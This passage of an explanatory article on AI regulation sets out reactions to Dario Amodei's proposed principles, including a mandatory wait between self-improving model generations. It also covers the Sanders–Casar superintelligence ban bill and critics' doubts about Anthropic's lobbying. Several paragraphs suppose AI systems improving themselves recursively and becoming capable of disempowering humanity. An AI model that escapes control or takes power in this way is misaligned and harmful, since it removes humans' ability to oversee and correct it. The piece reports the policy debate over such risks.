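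Common Dreams quotes several people who think Amodei asks for too little. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, says Amodei's proposed rules would let the industry get "dangerously close" to full recursive self-improvement and would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

The mandatory wait would have some effect, and a greater one the faster AI improved itself. If each model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, a chain of self-improving models could go through about four generations a year, or six with a wait of 60 days. That would be much slower for a company whose AI could otherwise build a successor every week. But each generation might be a much bigger step than today's. And because the wait applies only to models that are much more capable, a company might avoid it by making many small improvements, unless an agency counted them together.

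Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts they are strong enough to be effective. He thinks a company could meet the formal requirements of a risk assessment without learning anything from it, and he notes that Anthropic already wrote a safety document to comply with California's law while keeping its own separate policy. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine how dangerous a model might become.

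If they are right, the Sanders and Casar bill has the same problem, because its new department would have to recognize a system capable of disempowering humanity, presumably before anyone had finished building it. A limit on the computing power used in training would avoid this problem because officials could count chips, but it would also stop harmless models and miss dangerous ones that needed less computing power.

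Some people inside the companies prefer a ban anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who expects the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". He would rather have a crude rule than a precise one that comes too late. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, it had little chance in the Republican Congress. Power in Washington is shifting after the November elections, but Trump could still veto the bill.

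Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, goes further and doubts that Amodei's call was ever meant to succeed. He used the phrase "precalculatedly abortive" in the title of his reply to the September essay, and wrote that the founders' sincere worry is mixed with "crass self-interest" and elitism. Drawing on evolution and Freud, he argues that people have both selfish and generous motives and tell themselves stories that hide the conflict. That sounds more like self-deception than calculation, so it doesn't fit his title well. Goertzel has spent years trying to build AGI himself, which gives him a stake in who leads the field.

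A company could look responsible while giving up little if it asked only for things that others are sure to refuse. Parts of the September plan fit this description, since they depended on Trump and on Beijing. But Amodei also took steps that needed nobody's permission, including letting evaluators in and delaying a training run.

Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI has better evidence for a charge like Goertzel's. He says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, a draft written by the industry in October. It would have overridden some state laws and stopped the government from blocking a dangerous model unless catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic did support disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, but the October draft contradicts much of what Amodei asked for a month later. Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities.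 Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, and he suggests testing this by writing the bill Amodei describes and asking the company to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
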